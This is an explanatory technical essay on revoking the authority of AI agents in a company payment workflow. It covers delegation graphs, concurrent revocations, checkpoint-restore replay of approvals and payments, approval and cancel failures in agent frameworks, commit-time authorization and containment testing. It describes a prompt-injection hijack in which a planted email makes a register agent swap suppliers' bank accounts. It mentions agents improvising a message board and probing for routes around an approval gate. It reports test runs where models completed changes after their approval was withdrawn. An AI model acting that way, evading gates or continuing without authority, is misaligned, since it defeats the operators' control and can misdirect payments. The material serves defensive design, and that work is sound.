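The finance manager now decides that the planner no longer needs the register agent and withdraws that delegation, but the purchasing agent's delegation is still in force. Databases have long faced this situation. According to PostgreSQL's manual page for the *REVOKE* command, if users A and B both granted a privilege to C, A can withdraw only A's own grant, so C keeps the privilege through B's grant.

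Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a precise version of this rule for agents. A root is a party whose authority verifiers accept without asking who granted it, such as the two managers here. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path of delegations leads to it from a root. Let *G* be the full set of delegations and reach(*G*) the set of agents that have such a path. If the company withdraws delegation *e*, it should cut off these agents:

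```
reach(G) − reach(G without e)
```

An agent should lose access if it had a path from a root before the withdrawal and has none after it. Software can find these agents by tracing every path from the roots twice, once with the withdrawn link *e* and once without it.

| Delegation withdrawn | Agents left with no path | Cut off needlessly if the company revokes the whole subtree | Missed if the company revokes only among its own agents |
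|---|---|---|---|
| Planner → register agent | None | Register agent, lookup agent | None |
| Finance manager → planner | Planner, payments agent, helper, contracts agent | Register agent, lookup agent | Contracts agent |
| Planner → register agent and purchasing agent → register agent, together | Register agent, lookup agent | None | None |

Revoking a whole subtree removes access from every agent below the starting point, even those that have another parent. In the first row, this stops the purchasing department's work because of a change in finance. Liu and colleagues call this over-revocation. The opposite error, under-revocation, leaves an agent with authority it should have lost. In the second row, the company's records end at its boundary, so the contracts agent can keep using authority that came from the planner.

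The calculation has to run separately for each permission. If the planner lets the register agent read and change suppliers' bank accounts, and the purchasing agent lets it only read them, the register agent has two paths to read access but only one to write access. Withdrawing the planner's delegation should stop it from changing the accounts but leave it able to read them.

An agent that keeps access through a second path may still have unfinished work that began under the withdrawn one. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* warns that a shared agent left unchanged could launder the old authority by finishing finance jobs as though the purchasing manager had approved them. The paper requires an explicit, single-step switch to a grant that doesn't depend on the withdrawn one. In the example, the register agent would have to stop using the planner's token and continue only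 with one that came through the purchasing agent.

Liu and colleagues assume that one parent is enough. Some companies will want two managers to approve certain actions, and then withdrawing either approval should end the permission. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* handles both cases by listing the smallest sets of roots that are sufficient:

```
either manager is enough:   {finance}, {purchasing}
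both must approve:          {finance, purchasing}
any two of three managers:  {finance, purchasing}, {finance, legal},
                            {purchasing, legal}
```

The agent keeps the permission as long as at least one set has lost no member.

### Revocations that arrive together

In the third row of the example, the company withdraws both delegations to the register agent at once. Suppose two servers each handle one withdrawal, starting from the same record of delegations. The first finds that the register agent still has a path through purchasing, and the second finds that it still has a path through the planner. Neither server cuts off the register agent, so it keeps its authority with no valid parent.

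The error comes from calculating each withdrawal against the same old record and combining the results. A server would get the right answer if it updated the record after the first withdrawal and before handling the second, or if it removed both delegations before tracing the paths.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals in randomly generated graphs. Adding up the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets. They chose only delegations that led to the same shared agent, so the figure would be lower for a random mix of withdrawals. But companies do withdraw related delegations together when they close a project or clean up after a stolen key, and after a theft a missed agent may be dangerous.

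### How VERA worked in tests

VERA lets a verifier check the list of agents to cut off without asking a central service. The parent's organisation signs each delegation, and the child's organisation signs a list of all the delegations the child has accepted. When someone withdraws a delegation, the verifier receives an unbroken path of delegations for every agent that keeps access and the complete signed list for every agent that loses it. Without the signed list, a dishonest party could leave out the purchasing agent's delegation and make the register agent appear to have lost its last parent. In the tests, VERA rejected all 260 attempts to hide a delegation this way and all 500 revocations signed by a party with no right to issue them.

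In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph and recorded 500 traces of agents delegating to one another. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one parent. They then replayed 320 withdrawals in which the affected agent had another parent. VERA's rule kept the shared agent running in all 320, while revoking the subtree always cut it off. Across 1,960 withdrawals of every kind, subtree revocation selected exactly the right agents 35.7% of the time. Revocation within one organisation was exactly right 49% of the time and missed agents in all 880 cases where the effects crossed a boundary.

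VERA's perfect score was in one sense guaranteed, because its rule defines the right answer. The experiment is better evidence that software can collect the signed records from an existing agent framework without changing it. The 320 cases probably include only 16 distinct ones, because the 20 runs of each combination were deterministic repeats. The workflows were controlled examples rather than traffic from a real company. In 28 LangGraph applications by other developers, 31 of 47 workflow graphs contained a step with several predecessors, which is some evidence that sharing is common. But those graphs show the order of steps, which isn't always the same as who delegated to whom.

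VERA doesn't deliver revocations, so the exposure window still depends on the delivery method.

### Keeping the record of who granted what

A list of current permissions isn't enough to determine which agents should lose access when a grant is withdrawn. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares two organisations whose agents have identical access today. In both, the organisation delegates to agent 1, which delegates to agent 2. In one, the organisation also delegates to agent 2 directly. If each organisation withdraws agent 1's grant, agent 2 should keep its access only where the direct grant exists.

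Choi and colleagues prove that an exact record for n agents needs roughly n² bits per permission in the worst case. For 1,000 agents, that is about 125 kilobytes, so size is no reason to discard the record.

However, the record should not be stored in a language model's memory. Choi and colleagues gave four models 16 pairs of cases with the same current access but opposite correct answers. When given a short extract of past events, the models got both answers right in at most 2 of the 16 pairs. When a trusted record supplied the correct decision, they got both right in at least 15. The short extracts left out information the models needed, but in other tests models also answered wrongly when their notes contained enough information to decide correctly.

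### When an attacker controls the shared agent

The rule for withdrawing one delegation is dangerous if the register agent has been following planted instructions. Suppose an email tells it to replace suppliers' bank accounts with the attacker's. The finance manager notices and withdraws the planner's delegation. Under the rule, no agents are cut off, so the register agent keeps changing accounts under the purchasing manager's authority. The payments agent can then pay the attacker without exceeding its limits, because the false account is on the register.

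Liu and colleagues recognise that a compromised key calls for revoking the whole agent, and a hijack does too. The company can run the same calculation but remove the register agent instead of one arrow. The register agent and the lookup agent then both lose access, whatever the purchasing manager has granted.

Research on access control had separated these cases before anyone applied them to AI agents. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, point out that the reason for a revocation affects who else should lose access. If an employee moves to another job, the permissions that the employee gave to colleagues should usually stay in place. If the employee abused those rights, they should go as well. Cramer and Casini distinguish three strengths of revocation:

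| Strength | Whose grants it overrides | Effect if the finance manager revokes the register agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Only the revoker's own | The agent keeps access through the planner and through purchasing |
| Predecessor takes precedence | The revoker's, and those of anyone whose authority depends on the revoker | The agent keeps access through purchasing |
| Strong | Everyone's | The agent loses access |

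A revocation can also be resilient, meaning it blocks later grants until someone lifts it. VERA's rule is weak and does not block later grants, which suits an agent that a parent has merely stopped using. The revocation of a hijacked agent must be strong and resilient. Otherwise the purchasing agent, which has no information about the hijack, could delegate to that agent again.

Ordinary agents shouldn't have the power to block agents that other departments rely on, because a hijacked planner could use it to shut them all down. Cramer and Casini describe a user who removes someone's access by strong revocation and later turns out to be untrustworthy. If the system deleted the original grant, the victim stays locked out even after the untrustworthy user loses the power to revoke. To avoid this, the system can store each block as a separate record that stops applying when its issuer loses that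 power.

Letting many parties issue blocks also makes access hard to calculate, because one block can cancel the authority behind another. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues prove in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete* that deciding who has access can then be NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every large case. The problem is easy if every agent has only one parent, but shared agents have more than one. A company could instead let only its security team issue blocks. The verifier would then ignore every blocked agent and trace paths through the rest.

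### When an attacker controls one parent

The harder case is one where the planner has been hijacked but nobody has shown that the register agent is compromised. The purchasing agent still trusts the register agent, and under VERA's rule the register agent should keep its access. The argument for this is that the purchasing manager's authority never depended on the planner, and that a company that stops every agent near an incident will do itself more damage than the attacker does.

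But the purchasing agent's delegation records a decision made before the hijack, so it is no evidence about what the register agent has read since. The planner may have sent the register agent planted instructions in valid messages. The purchasing agent reads the register agent's answers, so it may be affected too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes attacks in which a planted instruction makes each agent that receives it pass it on.

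*Airlock* therefore tracks the authority that parents give to children separately from the data that agents read from one another. In its smart-home test, an assistant that controlled a lamp read a faulty schedule, and an alert flagged the schedule 15 seconds after the assistant started work. Blocking the schedule at its source let through an average of 13 wrong lamp commands per run, the same as doing nothing. Airlock halted every task that had read the schedule, and no wrong commands got through. An unrelated agent that controlled other devices kept working.

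In that case, this was no better than stopping the faulty agent's whole team, because the schedule was already in the assistant's memory and Airlock had to halt the assistant too. A second setting withdrew only the permission to control the lamp and let the assistant keep answering questions, some of them wrongly. The register agent could likewise lose its permission to change bank accounts but keep answering questions, though only for work where a wrong answer would do little harm. *Airlock* also assumes that agents don't try to evade the tracking and that all their messages pass through it. OpenAI's agents would have met neither condition, given their improvised message board.

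The second parent's trust is therefore a reason to keep the delegation but not the running copy of the agent. If the register agent has read anything from the planner since the hijack, the company should stop that copy, start a new one with an empty memory and a new key, and run it under the purchasing agent's grant. The purchasing department loses a few minutes. This depends on knowing when the hijack began. If nobody does, the company has to treat every message since it last trusted the planner as suspect.

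### Copies, replacements and backups

Starting a clean copy means giving the new copy authority and removing all authority from the old one. Agents that can modify or copy themselves often face this problem. Zhu and Wang, in their paper on self-modifying agents, consider an agent that may spend 100 units and makes two copies of itself. If each copy inherits its own 100-unit grant, the two can spend 200 in total.

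| Event | What happens if the new version inherits the old grant | Zhu and Wang's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Each copy can spend the full budget | The copies divide what is left, and the original loses its authority in the same step |
| Replacement | Both versions can act during the changeover | One transaction stops the old version and starts the new one |
| Restoring from a backup | Used approvals and spent money come back | The restored agent gets a new identity and needs new approval, and past spending still counts |

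Suppose the payments agent has spent €20,000 of a €50,000 limit when it makes two copies. The copies share the remaining €30,000, for example €15,000 each, and the original can no longer pay. Zhu and Wang's prototype is stricter than this general rule, because only one active copy at a time can hold a given permission. A company that wanted two payments agents to handle more invoices would have to modify it.

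Replacing an agent's old version with a new one has to happen in a single transaction, because a crash could otherwise happen between starting one and stopping the other. If the new version starts first, a crash can leave both able to pay until the system recovers, and if the old version stops first, it can leave neither able to. Zhu and Wang interrupted a replacement at 16 points while the system was saving it. The system recovered with only the old version active after 12 interruptions and with only the new one active after the other 4.

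Restoring an agent to an earlier state is a natural way to clean up after a hijack, but it can also restore approvals the agent has already used. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an employee who gets a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After the agent deletes it, the employee rewinds the agent to the moment before the deletion, when it still held the approval, and tells it to delete another customer's data. A server that checked only the signature accepted the reused approval in both attempts, while one that kept its own record of used approvals refused it.

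Zheng and colleagues also made an agent repeat payments by restoring it to a point before it had paid. The model then wrote a new request with a new reference number, which the bank's duplicate check didn't recognise. All 10 restores led to a second payment, compared with none in 10 runs without a restore. The bank was simulated, but they also found reports of repeated tool calls or related faults in 12 agent frameworks.

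If a company restores its authorization server from last night's backup, it may lose every revocation it has made today. Zheng and colleagues cite a report that a single-use token in Vault, a program for storing secrets, reappeared after someone restored the database. The company should keep its revocation records separately and reapply them before the server accepts requests.

After a revocation, Zhu and Wang allow a descendant to continue only with a new grant from a source that doesn't depend on the revoked ancestor. Renaming the agent or deleting the link to its old parent isn't enough. This resembles how a shared agent has to switch to a surviving root, except that the new grant comes from outside and the old version must already be inactive.

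Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 32 cases, of which 14 should succeed and 18 should fail, and it decided all of them correctly. A simplified version of delegation revocation, which wasn't VERA itself, got 23 right. Its errors included cases with copied budgets, overlapping replacements and restored agents. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases, so the perfect score shows only that the prototype follows its own rules on them. The results do suggest that a correct rule for withdrawing delegations won't control agents that can copy themselves. However, Zhu and Wang's protocol gives each agent exactly one parent, so it can't represent a register agent that answers to both finance and purchasing.

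## What revocation does not stop

Suppose the company has identified which agents should lose access, and every verifier starts refusing them at 10:01:00 on a Monday. The exposure window is then zero. But the hijacked payments agent had already scheduled a transfer for Friday, and that transfer still goes through. The containment time, which runs from the compromise to the last harmful effect, is about four days.

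Revocation ends an agent's authority to start new actions. Several kinds of effect can outlast it:

| What remains | In the payments example | Why revocation doesn't reach it | What might |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accepted action that is still running | A batch of 200 payments that the service began at 10:00:58 | The service checked the token when it accepted the batch | Cancelling the rest of the batch at the payment service |
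| Queued or scheduled work | The transfer due on Friday | The service runs the job itself and doesn't ask for the token again | Checking the approval when the job runs |
| A permanent change | The attacker's bank account on the supplier register | The record doesn't depend on the credential that created it | Restoring the old record |
| Data the agent has read | Contract terms that the agent sent to an outsider | Copies exist outside the company | Nothing, once an outsider has them |
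| A request to an agent that is still authorised | The planner's order that the register agent change a supplier's details | The register agent acts with its own valid credentials | Linking the request to the planner's withdrawn grant |

### Work already under way

An agent's work can continue after the agent itself has stopped, and operators can easily miss this. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* describes a shutdown in which the operator's cancel request succeeds, the issuer revokes the token, and the agent's process exits, but a remote worker can still act on a message the agent had already put in a queue.

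The paper's remedy has four steps:

1. The issuer retires the grant, so nobody can create new authority from it.
2. Each service that can cause an effect puts up a fence, a rule that refuses any later action under the retired grant, including actions from a queue.
3. Each service lists the actions it accepted before its fence went up.
4. A coordinator matches the messages that each service sent against those that others received.

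The matching step catches messages in transit. One service can accurately report that it has nothing left to send just before it sends a message, and another can report that nothing has arrived just before that message arrives. If any evidence is missing, the coordinator must report the result as undetermined, no matter how long it has waited.

In a small simulated test, cancelling the task did not stop an already scheduled action in either of two tries, and neither did retiring the grant without a fence. With the fence in place, the service refused the late action, even after a restart.

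*DelegateGuard* (2026) checks queued work when the worker wakes up and refuses the action if anyone has revoked any delegation above it. To do the same for the Friday transfer, the payment service would have to store which approval the transfer came from. It should then check that approval rather than the agent's five-minute token, which will have expired by Friday even if nothing is wrong.

Requests to other agents are the hardest to trace. If the register agent changes a supplier's details under the planner's delegation, a verifier can find the withdrawn grant. If the agent makes the change under its own standing permission because the planner asked it to, the request may exist only as text in a conversation. The company then has to search the message logs, as it does when a compromise spreads through genuine messages.

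### Stop buttons in agent frameworks

An operator who sees something wrong will often reject the action or cancel the run before thinking about tokens. Khan tested whether such controls work in six open-source frameworks: the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Each test was a small program with ordinary functions in place of a language model, so the result depended only on the framework. The tools wrote to a log at the moment when a real tool would have changed something outside. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure:

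| Control | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for approval | A parallel action runs while approval is pending | Failure in all five frameworks that can pause before an action |
| Reject | The parallel action has already happened | Failure in the same five |
| Resume after approval | An action from before the pause runs a second time | Failure in both versions of LangGraph, but not in the three others tested |
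| Cancel | An action takes effect after the framework reports the run as cancelled | Failure in all six, although some Python frameworks stopped tools that were written to be interruptible |
| Timeout | An action takes effect after the framework reports a timeout | Failure in three; CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had finished |

CrewAI has no pause before an action. It asks for a person's feedback afterwards.

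The approval failure happens because requests run in parallel. Suppose the payments agent's model issues two requests at once, one for a payment that needs the manager's approval and one for an email telling the supplier that the money is on its way. The framework runs each request in a separate branch and pauses only the payment's branch. The email goes out before the manager sees the approval prompt, so rejecting the payment cannot stop it.

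Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find which actions run while an approval is pending. All 577 actions in the same step as the pause ran, but none of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions after the approval on the same path. A developer can therefore protect an action by placing it after the approval step.

Frameworks don't formally promise that a pause stops everything, but LangGraph's documentation describes pausing the whole graph, not one branch. Khan calls the problem a mismatch between what operators are led to expect and what they get, which seems fair.

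### How often real models trigger the failure

Khan then connected four language models to a LangGraph workflow and ran three tasks 100 times with each. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, a sensitive action went ahead while approval was pending. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these runs, Llama 3.3 70B for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek's model for none. Every time a model requested the sensitive action together with other calls, the action went ahead without waiting for approval.

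We can learn little about the models from that perfect rate. Khan's workflow put the approval pause on one branch and the sensitive action on another, so any parallel request was bound to cause a leak. The 215 is better read as a count of how often these models make parallel requests, on tasks that Khan selected because they had produced such requests before.

Ordinary work looked safer. Khan examined 431 turns in which two models used tools on τ-bench, a retail and airline customer service benchmark written by other researchers. The models usually looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. In 71 turns they asked for a sensitive action, and none of those turns also included a harmless lookup. But GPT-4o requested two changes at once in 9 of its 52 turns with sensitive actions. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks with two independent actions, such as deploying a program and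 notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs.

The risk in everyday use therefore depends mostly on the task. An agent that pays one invoice will probably make its changes one at a time, but one that pays a supplier and updates the register may well do both at the same time.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that every action must pass. A short wrapper around each tool sends the gate the name of the run and a key that identifies the action. The wrapper performs the action only if the gate releases it. The gate makes four guarantees:

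1. It holds an action that needs approval until someone decides.
2. It never releases a rejected action, even if the agent submits it again.
3. It releases each action at most once.
4. After someone cancels a run, it refuses everything that the run submits and drops anything it was holding.

With the gate in place, none of the failures recurred in any of the six frameworks, and no action escaped in the 1,200 live runs. The gate also released all 20 approved changes in 20 τ-bench conversations, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds each.

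Khan proved the guarantees for a mathematical model of the gate's logic, covering any number of runs and actions, and separately checked about 75 million possible states of a smaller version. Khan also ran the model and the actual program on 12 million random operations and found no difference, though this does not prove that they always match. The work exposed two bugs, one of which could have released an action twice.

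The guarantees hold only if actions can reach the outside world solely through the gate, a condition known as complete mediation. If a developer forgets to wrap the email tool, its messages never reach the gate. Khan therefore had the Linux kernel block the tools' network access except to the gate, so a forgotten wrapper causes an error instead of an unchecked action. Further rules block other routes, such as shared files. These rules are essential for agents that write and run code, since Khan's guarantees don't cover a wrapper that an attacker controls. In July, OpenAI's agents looked for this kind of route around the gate.

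The third guarantee also depends on the key staying the same when the agent repeats an action. A payment's reference number would be a poor key, because the model wrote a new one after each restore in tests by Zheng and colleagues. The wrapper should build the key from something the model doesn't write, such as the invoice number in the company's records.

### Checking authority when the action takes effect

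The gate records that the manager approved an action, but not whether the reasons for the approval still hold. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization to deal with this. The service checks the agent's authority in the same indivisible operation that makes the change permanent, which is the last moment when the service can still withhold it. All of these conditions must hold at that moment:

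| Condition | In the payments example |
|---|---|
| The approval is live | The manager approved this payment and has not withdrawn the approval |
| The facts behind it are current | The supplier's bank details are the same as when the manager approved |
| Earlier steps are complete | The search agent has finished matching the invoice to a purchase order |
| The action is exactly the approved one | The payee, account and amount match |
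| The path is still open | Nobody has cancelled the run that sent the request |

A single approval has to satisfy every condition. Suppose the manager approves a payment, and then the supplier's bank details change. The manager approves a second payment to the new account but becomes suspicious and withdraws that approval. This leaves a live approval for the old account and a withdrawn one for the new account. A service that let different approvals satisfy different conditions would find one that is live and another that matches the current account, and would pay the new account without a live approval for it.

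### Checking at the start and at the end

A check at the start can't detect a later withdrawal, and moving the check closer to the action only narrows the gap. Santos-Grueiro compared the options using a ticket service and a separate approval service. Five models each prepared a change to a ticket, and the test then withdrew the approval at a chosen moment. The result was the same in all 15 runs of each combination:

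| What the system checks before the change | Approval withdrawn before the last check | Approval withdrawn just after the last check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Change applied | Change applied |
| Whether the ticket has changed, at the moment of writing | Change applied | Change applied |
| Approval and ticket, shortly before writing | Refused | Change applied |
| Approval, then a single-use reservation at the moment of writing | Refused | Refused |

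The ticket service can't lock the approval service's records while it writes, so the approval service issues a reservation for one exact change. The ticket service uses up the reservation in the same operation as the change. If the manager withdraws the approval after the reservation has been issued, the reservation still works until it expires.

A short reservation lifetime keeps this window small. With 16 programs working at once on separate tickets, a 300-millisecond reservation was long enough for at least 99.69% of changes in every repetition. Each reservation also permits only one specific change, so the company can count exactly how many changes might still go through.

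Another experiment examined whether agents stop by themselves. The models worked through 18 tasks under an instruction to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the test withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. These are the runs, out of 36 for each model, in which the agent finished the task without authority:

| Model | No signal | Notice sent to the agent | Status tool available |
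|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

(Anthropic's safety filters refused some of Fable's requests, so its figures cover only the runs it answered.)

The three strongest models nearly always stopped when they received a revocation notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool. Sending notices is therefore worthwhile for honest agents, but a notice can arrive too late, and a hijacked agent can ignore it. No unauthorised change went through when the service checked authority at the moment of the change. This was guaranteed because the service and the scoring used the same rule.

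The coding test better shows whether agents can still do useful work. Agents fixed a bug and then tried to publish the fix after the test had secretly withdrawn their approval. GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models published all 12 fixes when the service checked only that the target hadn't changed. When the service checked their authority, they published none to the live system. In 11 of the 12 cases, they used a separate approval to release the fix to a test environment instead, as their instructions allowed.

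Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for related faults in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all since fixed. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the product did. In the other five, the approval still applied after a relevant change, and in one of those OpenClaw ran a queued action after its operator had tightened the policy. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so they show that such faults occur but not how common they are.

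The approach blocks too many actions when approvals depend on too much information. When 16 programs tried to change the same ticket, only one succeeded, because its change made the other 15 approvals out of date. If each payment approval depended on the whole supplier register, one corrected phone number would block every waiting payment, so the approval should depend only on that supplier's bank details. The company also has to list the relevant facts correctly and send every change through the check. A revocation at 10:01:00 does not reverse a payment made at 10:00:59, when it met every condition.

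### What the company can undo

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agent actions by how far someone can reverse them:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading an invoice inside the company |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved copy, if no outsider has seen the change | An edit to a private draft |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | An order that the seller will cancel for a fixed fee |
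| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | A change to someone's access rights |
| Irreversible | Nothing works | Contract terms sent to an attacker |

Restoring brings back the earlier state, while compensating adds a new action that offsets the old one. A refund is compensation because the original payment stays in the records and the supplier may already have acted on it. A payment to an attacker may be hard or impossible to recover, depending on whether the bank can freeze the account in time.

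Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft ratings for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Of the 203 tools that change something, they rated 115 as irreversible and 31 as restorable. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 ratings, again with AI suggestions, 75 matched and 67 moved to a more serious class. The exact share of irreversible tools is therefore uncertain, but nothing in the review suggests that the draft exaggerated the problem.

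*POLAR* (2026) traces compensation to the saga pattern of 1987, which pairs each step of a long process with an action that offsets it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies this to agents by logging each action and undoing the latest first, without asking the language model to work out the recovery. The order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If the agent registered a false supplier and then paid it, the company should try to recall the payment before deleting the supplier record that the payment refers to.

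An offsetting action can also fail, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that recovery depends on what the outside service allows. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works and found that only 27 offered any way to roll back. None tested whether a system could undo an agent's outside actions after the agent's authority had lapsed, the situation a company faces after a revocation. The hijacked agent should not do the repair, so the company needs a separate recovery account with permission to reverse payments and restore records.

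### Cut access first, then roll back

If the company corrects the supplier register while the hijacked agent still has access, the agent can put the attacker's account back a tenth of a second later. Rolling back the agent too early is also dangerous, since a restored agent may pay twice. Zheng and colleagues describe how a dishonest payee could exploit this. If the payee runs a service that the agent calls after paying, that service can crash the agent on purpose. The framework then restores the agent to a point before the payment, the agent pays again, and the payee can repeat the attack.

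For the payments agent, a safe order would be:

1. Revoke its authority at the issuer and block it at every verifier.
2. Make the payment service refuse queued and scheduled work that came from the withdrawn authority.
3. Let any half-finished transaction complete or cancel as a whole, so the books still balance.
4. List what the agent did, using the payment service's records and not the agent's own account.
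5. Undo or compensate for those actions from the recovery account, latest first.
6. Start a clean replacement with new approvals.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* sets out a similar sequence for withdrawn delegations. It also requires a record of how long the revocation took to spread and what the agent completed before then, and it requires a person to be called in if the delay exceeds the declared limit. If money has already left, someone should immediately ask the bank to freeze it, without waiting for the other steps, because that request doesn't depend on the agent's access.

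Step 5 can itself do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else edit it afterwards, and then restored the saved copy. The restore erased the other person's work in all eight cases. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file for a person to sort out when they were on the same line. Restoring last night's supplier register would erase the purchasing department's corrections from this morning, so the company should reverse only the hijacked agent's entries. Cutting access first makes this easier because the list of entries to reverse stops growing.

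*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that a result an agent has saved can survive the loss of access to its source, so the company should clear the memories and shared files of any agents that received the data. The company can't recall data that has already left its systems, but it can make some of it useless, as Cloudflare did by replacing the API tokens in its stolen support cases. Contract prices and customers' names can't be replaced, so the only protection for them is to limit what the agent can read.

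## Testing whether a compromised agent is contained in time

A company can plan the right order for cutting off a hijacked payments agent and still not know how long the steps take. The authorization server, the verifiers, the scheduled jobs or the person on call may be slower than the design assumes. The company can measure the delay by deliberately compromising one of its own agents and timing each step.

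The test needs a claim that could turn out to be false. "We can revoke any agent quickly" can't fail, because it leaves open the kind of compromise, the start of the clock and the meaning of "quickly". A testable claim has this form: after a compromise of a stated kind, no verifier accepts a harmful action later than *T* seconds or beyond *N* actions. For the payments agent, the company might complete it like this:

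| Part of the claim | Payments example |
|---|---|
| Compromise | An attacker controls everything the payments agent's model outputs |
| Start of the clock | The moment the attacker gains control |
| Harmful action | Any payment that the finance manager didn't authorise |
| Verifiers | All four copies of the payment service, and the supplier register |
| *T* | 900 seconds |
| *N* | 10 payments of up to €5,000 each |
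| Observation | One week, so that it includes scheduled transfers |

The payment service can enforce *N* from the first request, even if nobody notices the attack. But if the limit resets every week, an undetected attacker can take another €50,000 the next week. The company therefore also needs *T*, which depends on a person or system detecting the attack.

### Where the time goes

Containment time has four parts:

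```
containment time = detection + decision + delivery + work still finishing
```

| Part | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The attacker gains control | A person or monitor raises an alert |
| Decision | The alert | Someone orders the revocation |
| Delivery | The order | The last verifier stops accepting the agent's actions |
| Work still finishing | The last accepted action | The last harmful effect |

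Suppose the company takes 600 seconds to detect a hijack and 40 seconds to deliver the revocation, and the other two parts are negligible, for a total of 640 seconds. A delivery method that takes 2 seconds would cut the total by about 6%, to 602 seconds. Halving the detection time instead would cut it by 47%, to 340 seconds. At 10 calls a second, the agent could make 6,400 calls in the original design, 6,020 with faster delivery and 3,400 with faster detection.

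Most research on revocation concerns how to deliver it. Deochake acknowledges that heartbeats don't limit how long detection takes, so the full exposure is the detection time plus the heartbeat window. Faster delivery still helps when detection is quick, or when a manager withdraws an approval and there is no attack to detect.

The last part is easy to record as zero by mistake. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that runs agents, a tester interrupted a 30-second command after 4 seconds. The software immediately reported that the command was "aborted before completion", but in all three attempts the command finished and made its change. In a separate run, a command with a 3-second timeout kept running after the software reported the timeout. A company that timed the stop from these messages would have missed the effects that followed.

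### Delivered but not enforced

The authorization server's own report is just as poor a guide to when delivery ended. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, separate the path of a revocation into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has put the message in its queue |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message |
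| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored it |
| C4 | Every verifier has confirmed that it now refuses the agent |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has occurred at any verifier during a fixed period |

They built a system on 16 cloud machines to show what can go wrong between C3 and C4. An identity server sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver passed it on to four gateways that check tool calls. After the revocation, a program replayed 225 fixed calls that would each write a file or database row. In the fault condition, a network rule blocked one receiver from reaching its gateways and left every other connection working.

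That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation, yet its four gateways accepted all 112 calls that reached them, and every call took effect. The result was the same in 30 rounds and in another 30 on a separately built set of machines. No call got through when delivery worked normally or after the repair. The share of calls that leaked, 49.8%, depends on how the experiment divided the calls between the receivers, so it doesn't estimate how often such faults happen.

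Liu and colleagues then compared three rules for declaring a revocation complete, using eight test cases of which only one was truly complete. A rule that accepted C3 was wrong in seven cases, and one that accepted C4 was wrong in five, because a verifier can confirm the revocation after letting an action through. The full rule made no errors, but the researchers had designed both the rule and the cases. It treats a recorded violation as permanent, so a late confirmation can't change a failed revocation to a successful one.

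### A test procedure

The company can adapt this design to its own agents:

1. Fix the claim before the first run, along with the list of verifiers, the attacker's script and an allowance for measurement error. Without an allowance, a tester may count a result slightly over the bound as a pass, as Deochake did.
2. Register a test supplier whose bank account belongs to the company. The attacker's payments will then pass through the real payment service without losing money.
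3. Synchronise the clocks of every machine that keeps records. Liu and colleagues required agreement within 10 milliseconds.
4. Replace the payments agent's model with a script that behaves as badly as its access allows. It should call at full speed, ignore stop orders, exchange tokens, start helpers, save heartbeats and schedule payments for later.
5. Confirm that the attacker can pay the test supplier. If it can't do so before the revocation, its failure afterwards is no evidence that the revocation worked.
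6. Let the monitoring system and the person on call respond with their normal tools and no warning. To measure delivery alone, order the revocation directly and report that result separately.
7. Keep the attacker running until the observation period ends. Record the last action that each verifier accepted, and use the bank's records to find the last payment that took effect.
8. Check that agents outside the revocation, such as the search agents, still work.
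9. Declare a failure if any verifier exceeded either limit. If a verifier's record is missing, the result is undetermined.

Suppose a delivery test of the payment service's four copies gives these results:

| Copy | Last payment accepted after the order | Records complete? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 seconds | Yes |
| 2 | 1.4 seconds | Yes |
| 3 | 31 seconds | Yes |
| 4 | None found | No |

The average of the three known times is 11.2 seconds, but the attacker would use copy 3, so the delivery time is at least 31 seconds. It could be longer, because copy 4 may have accepted payments that nobody recorded.

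The program that decides whether a test passes also needs testing. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* reports that its separately written checker accepted all 17 genuine records and rejected all 44 that the researchers had altered to hide a rule violation.

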